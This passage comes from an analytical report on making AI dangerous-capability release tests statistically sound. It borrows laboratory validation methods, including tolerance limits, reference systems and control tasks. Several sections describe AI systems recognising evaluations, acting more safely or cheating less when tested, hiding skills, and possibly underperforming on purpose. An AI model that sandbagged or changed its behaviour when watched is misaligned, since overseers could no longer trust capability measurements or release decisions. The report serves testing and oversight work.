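| 60% | 52% | −8 | −16.1 |
| 80% | 70% | −10 | −18.1 |

The profile needs only a lower acceptance limit, because only a test that reads too low could let a dangerous system through. If the developer accepts underestimates of up to 15 points, the test is valid for systems with an ability of up to about 53%, where the lower line crosses −15. That range just includes the decision limit of 50%. But an allowance of 15 points makes sense only if the lowest worrying score is at least 65%.

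Nobody could draw this profile today with real figures for a dangerous capability. The experiments with hidden skills used mostly small or older models and tasks such as school mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. Taylor and colleagues included 78 hacking challenges, but only one of their models hid its skill at them. A profile would need several reference systems at each level, because with only one, nobody could tell whether an error came from the test or from a peculiarity of that system. Somebody would also have to certify the systems' abilities, as specialist suppliers do for chemical reference materials, and keep the tasks secret from developers who might train on them.

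Model weights that anyone can download would make good reference systems in one respect, because they do not change over time. The software that runs the model and the tools it uses would also have to stay the same.

### A test that reads eight points low

Suppose the developer has only one reference system, known to solve 60% of the tasks, and it scores 52%. The test reads 8 points low. If it does the same for the invented system, the upper limit for the next run rises from 49.1% to

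49.1 + 8 = 57.1%.

This is above the decision limit of 50%, so the system fails. A bias of 0.9 points would have been enough to fail it. More runs would make the estimate of 41% more precise but would not reduce its bias.

Testing one reference system cannot show whether the error is a fixed number of points or a fixed share of the score. If the test always recovers 52/60, or about 87%, of a system's ability, the corrected limit is 49.1/0.867 ≈ 56.7%. Adding a fixed 8 points instead gives 57.1%. The difference hardly matters here, but a system scoring 10% would have a corrected score of 11.5% with the proportional correction and 18% with the fixed one.

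The 8-point correction is also uncertain. Suppose the 52% has a standard error of 1.6 points, like the invented system's average, and the 60% has a standard error of 2 points. Including both errors raises the corrected limit by less than a point, because the scatter of the next run is much larger. A greater uncertainty is whether the correction applies to the new system at all.

### Would the correction fit another system?

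ICH requires a laboratory to test accuracy under normal conditions, with the other ingredients of the sample present. Those ingredients, which chemists call the matrix, can change the reading, so a method that recovers 99% of a drug from pure water may recover much less from a syrup. In a capability test, the rest of the model corresponds to the matrix, so the matrix changes with every new model.

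The experiments give little reason to expect the same correction to work for every model. In the auditing game, different harmless models responded to different prompts, so Taylor and colleagues found comparison with a trusted reference model "ineffective and misleading". The method that altered internal activity recovered a share of the hidden gap more than twice as large in one model family as in another.

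A developer with several reference systems could treat the correction as one more quantity that varies. Suppose four systems, all with a known ability of about 60%, read 3, 5, 8 and 12 points low. These invented errors average 7 points, with a standard deviation of 3.9. The simple tolerance formula then gives an upper 95% limit for the error of a fifth system:

7 + 2.35 × 3.9 × √(1 + 1/4) ≈ 17 points.

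Combining this uncertainty with the scatter of the invented runs gives an upper limit of about 59% for the next run, corrected for bias. That is only two percentage points above the limit with a single reference system, because a large error in the correction and an unusually high run would rarely occur together.

The calculation assumes that the new system resembles another draw from the same group as the four reference systems. There is good reason to doubt this, because expert certification takes time and the reference systems will usually be older and less capable than the system awaiting release. Newer systems may need less help from scaffolding, as Barnett and Thiergart suggest, which would reduce the bias. But they may also be better at concealing what they can do.

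AI developers could borrow a laboratory method for getting around the matrix problem. When a laboratory cannot reproduce all the ingredients of a sample, ICH allows it to add the substance to the actual sample and compare the readings before and after. Similarly, a developer could make a copy of the new system, train the copy to hide a skill that the original demonstrably has, and measure how much of that skill the standard test recovers. This would measure the test's bias on the right model, but only for skills that somebody had already brought out and only for the kind of concealment trained into the copy.

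Even an imperfect reference system would be useful as a routine control. Laboratories regularly run what ICH calls a system suitability test to confirm that a method is working. The AI developer could run the same reference system in every series. If the reference system scored several points higher than usual in series 3, when the invented system averaged 45%, the cause would probably be the conditions that week.

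### Systems that recognise tests

All these checks measure how a system performs in a test. The developer also has to assume that the system will behave in use as it does in the test, or in statistical terms, that the two behaviours are exchangeable. Analysts can rely on this assumption in an assay because a tablet behaves the same whether or not it is being measured.

On 2 December 2026, the AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The research group Neo Research found that two models from other developers, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests,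 according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

The 96% comes from an alignment evaluation, which examines how a system chooses to behave, so it does not measure how often the model would recognise a capability test. It also does not show that the model behaved differently. A hacking task with a hidden flag is fairly obviously a test, but the result is still informative if the system tries as hard as it would for an attacker.

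Some systems behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). Peralice calls the work very tentative and chose this line because it had been the most revealing in earlier tests, so other wordings may have a smaller effect.

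*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in tests and in real use. All six acted safely less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a substantial one. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. This may help explain the effect on Fable 5.2, since the added line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence.

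The size and even the direction of the effect are therefore hard to guess for a new system. In its report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

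The most worrying possibility in a capability test is that a system recognises the test and deliberately does badly. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AI Security Institute report, says that as of January 2026 there was no evidence of models doing this spontaneously, though some could do it when told to. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based part of its safety argument on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but listed as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger, and awareness of tests more common, than the company believed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

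Repeating the same test cannot reveal consistent underperformance. If a system imitates a weaker one in every run, its scores will have the weaker system's average and scatter, and the tolerance limit will correctly predict the next test score but not what the system does for an attacker.

More runs can help only if the system recognises the test on some attempts but not others. The 12 invented runs contain 1,440 attempts. If the system considered that it was being tested in 96% of them, only about 58 would remain for comparison, probably concentrated in a few unusual tasks. A better plan is to present the same tasks in different ways, some resembling ordinary work, and compare the scores. A clear difference would show that the setting matters, but similar scores would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the system might have recognised every version as a test.

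### Tasks seen in training

A system that saw some of the tasks during training may remember the answers. If it has seen 12 of the 120 tasks and always solves them, it can score 41% overall by solving only about 34% of the other 108. The score would then overstate its success rate on unseen tasks by nearly 7 points.

An extreme example from the auditing game is a test of tic-tac-toe against a computer opponent that always played the same moves. After training on a single demonstration, most of the models came close to a perfect score because they could win by repeating the moves they had seen. Their scores were not evidence that they had become experts at the game in general.

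Remembered answers are a serious problem for most benchmarks because they inflate the system's score. In a release decision, a higher score on a dangerous capability makes release harder for the developer to justify, so the error is on the cautious side. However, remembered answers become dangerous if the reference systems have seen the tasks. Suppose the reference system that scored 52% would have scored only 46% on unfamiliar tasks of the same difficulty. The true bias would be 14 points, and the developer's correction of 8 points would be too small.

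Training can also make the score too low. Taylor and colleagues warn that a shallow attempt to remove a dangerous capability may only hide it. If a developer trained its system not to perform tasks like those in the test, the system might fail all 120 but still succeed at other tasks an attacker would choose.

Repeating the test does not help in either case. A system solves a memorised task every time, so the results look just like reliable skill. Fresh tasks can reveal the problem, but a second random set of 120 is not a sensitive check. The choice of tasks alone gives the difference between two sets a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so a drop of 7 points would not be surprising even without memorised answers. The developer would do better to write a new version of each original task, with the same difficulty but a different solution, and compare the results in pairs.

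### Better tools after release

GPT-4 Turbo's improvement from 5% to 71% came from new scaffolding around an unchanged model. If the first testers had repeated their runs a thousand times, they would have obtained a very precise estimate near 5%. Allowing more attempts shows what a system can achieve with luck, and this accounted for the rise from 71% to 100%, but it cannot show what the system could do with a tool that nobody has built yet.

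Barnett and Thiergart think that testers could in principle allow for this when the danger comes from human misuse, because testers only need to find more of what a system can do than attackers will. They may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training or permission to fine-tune the model. Those advantages disappear if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that fine-tuning needs examples, so it cannot bring out the ability to find kinds of security flaw that no human has discovered. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments that fine-tuning works well on current models but may fail when a system's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the demonstrations.

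To estimate the likely improvement, a developer could rerun systems it tested a year ago on the same tasks with today's tools and record how many points each one gains. With several such systems, the tolerance formula would give an upper limit for the next one's gain, as it did for the bias of a fifth reference system. A single breakthrough like Naptime would make that limit very high if the data included it, or far too low if it came a month after the calculation.

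## Turning the limit into a release decision

The 12 invented runs gave upper limits from 44.8% to about 58%, depending on the claim and the type of interval. A developer who chooses the claim and interval type after seeing the results can pick whichever limit suits it. To prevent this, the developer can write down, before the first run, a rule that turns any possible set of scores into a decision.

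### The rule written out

| Part of the rule | In the invented plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 95% of this system's runs on these 120 tasks, with the listed tools and budget, score below L |
| Decision limit L | 50% |
| Share β and confidence γ | 95% and 95% |
| Design | Four series of three runs, each series in a different week after a fresh installation; every run counts |
| Bias allowance | A fixed number of points, estimated from reference systems and added to the calculated limits |
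| Who runs it | A team with no say in the release; an outside tester receives a copy of every log |
| Outcomes | Below the limit, above it or undecided, each with a stated consequence |

The claim in the table is the stricter reading of the developer's original claim, so it needs a β-content limit. The developer also needs a lower limit to get three outcomes. Both limits are for the 95th percentile.

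- If the upper limit is below L, the system is below the limit and the runs support the claim.
- If the lower limit is at or above L, the system is above the limit and the runs contradict the claim.
- If L lies between the two, the result is undecided.

For the invented runs, the lower limit is about 44% and the upper limit about 58%, both at 95% confidence and before any bias allowance, so the result is undecided. With the same spread, the average would have to be about 33% or lower for the system to pass, and about 47% or higher to show that it is above the limit. The undecided range is wide because there are only four series.

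If a rule does not specify what happens after an undecided result, people can still argue for release. OpenAI faced an undecided result in August 2026, when it could not yet rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the safeguards it strengthened in the meantime, including the security of its research environments and the monitoring of its models' written reasoning.

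The invented plan could do the same. After an undecided result, the developer would keep the safeguards it uses for systems above the limit and run a stated number of additional series. Since these give the system another chance to pass, the plan has to split the permitted error between the two stages. Requiring 97.5% confidence at each stage keeps the total chance of a wrong pass at 5% or less.

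### Two errors and what they cost

The rule can wrongly release a system that is above the limit or hold back one that is below it. With a fixed number of runs, reducing the rate of one error raises the rate of the other. The table shows the results for the invented runs under different requirements. The β-content limits come from Krishnamoorthy and Mathew's simulation method.

| Requirement | Upper limit | Result |
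|---|---|---|
| Long-run average below 50%, with 95% confidence | 44.8% | Pass |
| Next run below 50%, β-expectation limit | 49.1% | Pass |
| 95% of runs below 50%, with 75% confidence | about 50% | On the line |
| 95% of runs below 50%, with 80% confidence | about 51% | Undecided |
| 95% of runs below 50%, with 90% confidence | about 54% | Undecided |
| 95% of runs below 50%, with 95% confidence | about 58% | Undecided |
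| Next run below 50%, with 8 points added for bias | 57.1% | No pass |

A developer who uses the average accepts that single runs may well reach 50%. A developer who uses the β-expectation limit will often pass a system that is exactly at L, and one who uses the β-content limit with 95% confidence will often hold back harmless systems. If the invented system's true average and spread equal the estimates, it would need about 30 series of one run each to have an 80% chance of passing.

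The costs of the two errors suggest a value for γ. Let R be the harm from releasing a system that is above the limit, and H the loss from holding back one that is below it. If q is the probability that the system is below the limit, releasing it does less expected harm than holding it back when

(1 − q) · R < q · H, or q > R/(R + H).

Release requires q to exceed 75% if a wrong release is three times as bad as a wrong delay, 95% if it is 19 times as bad, and 99% if it is 99 times as bad. The invented runs support the claim with about 75% confidence, so releasing the system would be reasonable only for someone who thinks a wrong release is at most three times as bad as a wrong delay. This comparison is approximate because it uses γ in place of q, which also depends on what the developer believed before the test.

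β depends on how much a single high score matters. If L is well below the level at which experts would worry, an occasional run above it is harmless and 90% may be enough. If L has no such margin, β should be higher. In the invented example, β matters less than γ. Taking the estimated average and spread at face value, raising β from 95% to 99% moves the percentile from 46.9% to 49.4%, which is still below L. Raising γ from 75% to 95% moves the limit by eight points.

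### A fixed gate or one piece of evidence

A developer can use the rule as a gate, releasing a system under the planned conditions only if it passes. The developer can also treat the interval as one piece of evidence in a wider argument that the system is safe.

The main attraction of a gate is that other people can check it. Anyone with the scores can repeat the calculation, and a manager who wants to release a system that fails the gate has to break a published rule. Rules written in words are easier to interpret loosely, and companies can also replace them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original safety policy defined capability levels and the protections each one required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In February 2026 it released a substantially different version.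 In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi criticizes the change for breaking promises that many people had relied on for important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

Anthropic could still have rewritten its policy if it had used a numerical gate, but the change would have been easier to see, because readers can tell a limit of 60% from a limit of 50%.

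But a gate works only if L is well chosen. When developers find it hard to tell whether a system has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic does, setting a precise number may only hide their uncertainty. A gate also depends only on the score. A system that scores 45% but has publicly downloadable weights may be more dangerous than one that scores 55% but runs behind strong safeguards. Staff who know that release depends on a 50% cutoff also have a reason to choose tasks and tools that keep the score down.

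The two approaches can work together if the wider argument can only make the decision stricter. The developer could use it to hold back a system that passed the gate, for instance because the system seemed to recognise the test, but not to release one that failed, unless the developer first published a change to the rule and the reasons for it. This arrangement depends on a defensible L. If human results or studies of real assistance support the number, a gate seems justified even though it will hold back some harmless systems. If the developer just picked 50%, as in the invented example, it would be more honest to publish the interval as evidence than to use it as a gate.

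### How a gate gets weaker

Suppose a system is exactly at the limit and the rule gives it a 5% chance of passing. If the developer repeats the whole test until the system passes, the chance of a wrong pass within three independent tries is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

The chance of passing at least once in ten tries is 40%. Repeated tries weaken the β-expectation rule more, because such a system already passes a single try of 12 independent runs 36% of the time. With three tries, its chance of passing at least once rises to 74%.

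A developer may make repeated tries without being dishonest, for example by testing several versions of a system during training and releasing the one that passes. If further training reduced the capability, the new test is justified. But if the versions are equally capable, testing each one is much like testing one system several times. The developer can guard against this by registering every test before it starts and pooling the results of versions it has no reason to think differ.

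Dropping runs has a similar effect. In the invented data, series 3 had the highest average, 45%. Suppose somebody decides afterwards that the servers were faulty that week and removes the series. The other nine runs average 39.7% and have a smaller spread, so the β-expectation limit falls from 49.1% to 46.1%. The strict β-content limit hardly changes, because losing a series also makes the estimate of the spread less certain. There may be good reasons to exclude a series, but the plan should list them, and somebody who has not seen the scores should decide whether they apply.

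Raising L is the simplest way to weaken the gate. If the developer raises it to 60% after seeing the results, the same 12 runs pass even at 95% confidence. Smaller late changes, such as a reduced token budget, a stricter grader, or a switch from the β-content limit to the β-expectation limit, can do the same less visibly. An outside tester who holds a dated copy of the plan can detect all of these changes. Runs that the developer made privately beforehand to find out which plan the system would pass are harder to detect.

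### Several dangerous capabilities

Whether a developer that tests for several capabilities needs a statistical correction depends on what it wants to guarantee.

Suppose a developer tests for five capabilities and will release the system only if it passes all five tests. A wrong release then requires a wrong pass on at least one capability that is above its limit. If each test has a 5% chance of a wrong pass, the chance of a wrong release is at most 5%, however many tests there are, so the developer doesn't need to correct for running several tests. The chance comes close to 5% when one capability is at its limit and the system easily passes the other four tests. If two capabilities are at their limits and the tests are independent, the system has to pass both by mistake, and the chance falls to 0.25%.

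The developer might also want to publish five separate statements, each saying that the system lacks a particular capability. If all five capabilities are at their limits and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one statement is false is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

This matters when people use the statements separately. A biosecurity agency, for example, might use only the one about pathogens. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections for testing several capabilities at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which leaves 1% for each of the five tests. For the rare-success test that allows no successes, each capability then needs 459 attempts instead of 299 to support a success rate below 1%.

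The Simes correction is less demanding. It uses p-values, each of which is the probability of a result at least as reassuring as the one observed if the capability were exactly at its limit. The tester sorts the five p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If any of them is at or below its own level, the tester can conclude that at least one capability is below its limit, but the basic form of the correction does not identify which. A developer who wants a statement about each capability needs Bonferroni or an extension of Simes.

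Requiring a system to pass every test protects the public, but it also makes it harder for a harmless system to pass. With 12 series of one run each, a system like the invented one has a 91% chance of passing a single test under the β-expectation rule, but only a 62% chance of passing five independent tests. Under the strict rule, its chance is 40% for each test and about 1% for all five. A developer that tests for many capabilities therefore needs more series for each one.

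### Four samples out of six

A release test describes a system and a set-up only at the time of the test. Laboratories face the same problem with their methods, so they keep checking them after validation. In a common check from the FDA's guidance, the laboratory adds six control samples of known content to each day's work. It accepts the day's results if at least four of the six readings are within 15% of their true values.

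Boulanger and colleagues calculate how well this works. If π is the share of all readings that fall within 15%, and readings are independent, the number of good control readings follows a binomial distribution. The chance of accepting the day's results is

Pr(4 or more good readings out of 6) = 15π⁴(1 − π)² + 6π⁵(1 − π) + π⁶.

A run passes with a probability of 90% at π = 80%, but only 68% at π = 2/3. Some earlier publications proposed two thirds as the standard for validating a method, because a run passes when four of its six results are acceptable. A laboratory that followed them could approve a method and then reject 32% of its runs, although the method had not changed. Boulanger and colleagues therefore recommend requiring 80% at validation.

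The rule protects the laboratory's clients much less, because it accepts 34% of runs even when only half of all readings are within 15%. Six samples are too few to protect both the laboratory and its clients. Requiring all six readings to be within 15% would cut the 34% to under 2%, but it would also reject 74% of runs from a method that gets 80% of its readings within 15%.

Boulanger and colleagues work out how many samples are enough with a method manufacturers use to inspect batches of goods. The client names a share of good readings that is too low and the largest acceptable chance of passing at that share. The laboratory names a share that is good enough and the smallest acceptable chance of passing at that share. The table gives the sample size and pass mark that meet both requirements.

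| Too low for the client | Good enough for the laboratory | Each side accepts a 20% risk | Each side accepts a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 14 of 19 | 26 of 36 |
| 70% | 80% | 42 of 55 | 96 of 127 |
| 70% | 90% | 12 of 14 | 21 of 25 |
| 80% | 90% | 34 of 39 | 74 of 86 |

Boulanger and colleagues consider such numbers impractical for daily laboratory work. They suggest methods that use the size of each error, or earlier results, instead of just counting good readings.

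### Controls in every series

An AI developer may be able to use the larger numbers of controls, because a program can run and grade them. According to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q14 Guideline on analytical procedure development* (2023), a laboratory's system suitability test can include positive and negative controls, and a result is valid only if the test succeeds.

For hacking tasks, positive controls could be tasks that a reference system has solved in every earlier run. If the reference system starts to fail them, the tools or servers are probably faulty and the new system's score may be too low. Negative controls could be tasks with no solution. A "success" on one of these would mean that the grader had made a mistake or that the system had cheated. Suppose the developer wants to accept a series if 90% of the positive controls would normally succeed and reject it if only 80%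 would, with a 10% risk of each kind of error. The developer then needs 86 positive controls, and the reference system must solve at least 74 of them. These risks are approximate because one server fault can affect many tasks at once.

Control tasks detect failures but not small changes in difficulty. The reference system's average on the full test in each series is a better check for small changes, but it is still not very sensitive. If the reference system varies as much as the invented one, its average over three runs has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points between series. A check that flags only differences of more than two standard deviations would then detect a lasting 3-point drop in only about one series in seven. Cusum charts, one of the methods that Boulanger and colleagues suggest, add up the deviations from series to series, so a small drop that persists becomes visible.

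The released system needs its own follow-up rule, consistent with the rule used at release. Suppose exactly 95% of a system's runs score below 50%, and the developer makes one run in a fresh set-up every month. If one score of 50% or more counts as a failure, the system has a 46% chance of failing within a year without having changed. If the developer instead counts a failure only after three such scores in 12 months, the chance of a false alarm falls to 2%. But if the share of runs below 50% drops to 80%, this second rule has only a 44% chance of detecting the change within a year. Like the four-of-six rule, it favours the party that does the testing. The developer could improve it by adding runs in more set-ups, or by calculating a new tolerance limit from all the recent scores.

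### When to test again

Some events should lead to a new test before the next scheduled one. The ICH guideline matches the amount of new validation work to the size of the change. The last column below is a suggested equivalent for AI tests.

| Change in the laboratory | What the guideline recommends | Equivalent for an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| A method based on a different principle | Full validation, plus evidence that the new method can replace the old one | New kinds of task or grading: validate the whole test again |
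| A change within the same principle | New validation of the properties affected | New software or grader version: run the reference systems again |
| Transfer to another site | New validation, a comparison of results, or a justification for doing neither | Another organisation runs the test: compare reference systems at both |
| A change in the product | Reassess whether the method is still suitable | More training, better tools or a larger budget: repeat the full release test |

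For methods that depend on a statistical calibration model, the guideline also recommends confirming performance periodically and after events such as unexpected production problems or scheduled instrument maintenance. A developer could similarly retest when someone publishes better scaffolding, or when users get a released system to do something it failed to do in the test.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, use a mathematical model to study what happens when testing falls behind. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and treat the most severe danger that testers detect as a lower bound on what a system can do. In the simplest case, where the tests are equally sensitive everywhere, the chance of detecting that a system has passed a threshold is

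1 − e^(−kd),

where d is the distance past the threshold and k is the sensitivity of the tests. With k = 1, the chance is 63% at a distance of one unit and 86% at two. Just past the threshold it is close to zero, so even good tests tend to detect a crossing late, and infrequent testing adds to the delay. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current estimate of what systems can do and tests for more severe dangers, which limits how late a detection can be. The model is theoretical, and the authors acknowledge that estimating the sensitivity of real tests will usually be difficult.

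### What developers and auditors do now

Developers have begun to reassess their systems on a schedule. According to AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced Risk Reports every three to six months, covering what the company's models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections are in place. Outside experts must review the reports under certain conditions. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. The current policy also covers reviewers' access and what a review should contain.

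OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. The programme has procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors will examine OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their work could support a wider safety argument, but it differs from rerunning a capability test against a fixed limit.

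In September, President Trump and the heads or representatives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
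- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It had no deadlines until the White House published a timetable on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board committees is softer, since the companies "will aim to" convene them by the same date to review compliance, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

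Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that no deadline applies to the auditors' work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and release several models before the first audit is complete. None of the five dated commitments sets a score limit, a number of runs or an interval for retesting.

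The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not say what qualifications auditors need, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound. An auditor who agrees to a narrow scope can issue a favourable report that leaves out the main risks, and one who helped design the controls has a reason to approve them.

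Desai proposes that auditors disclose their commercial relationships before starting, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. In one existing service, the US accountants' body AICPA and the AI certifier AIUC have combined a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

Companies could include a decision rule in the minimum standards due in January. An auditor could check whether the company fixed L before testing, counted every run and followed its own rule after an undecided result, without having to judge how dangerous the model is. The auditor would need the dated plan and the complete logs, including those of tests the company abandoned.
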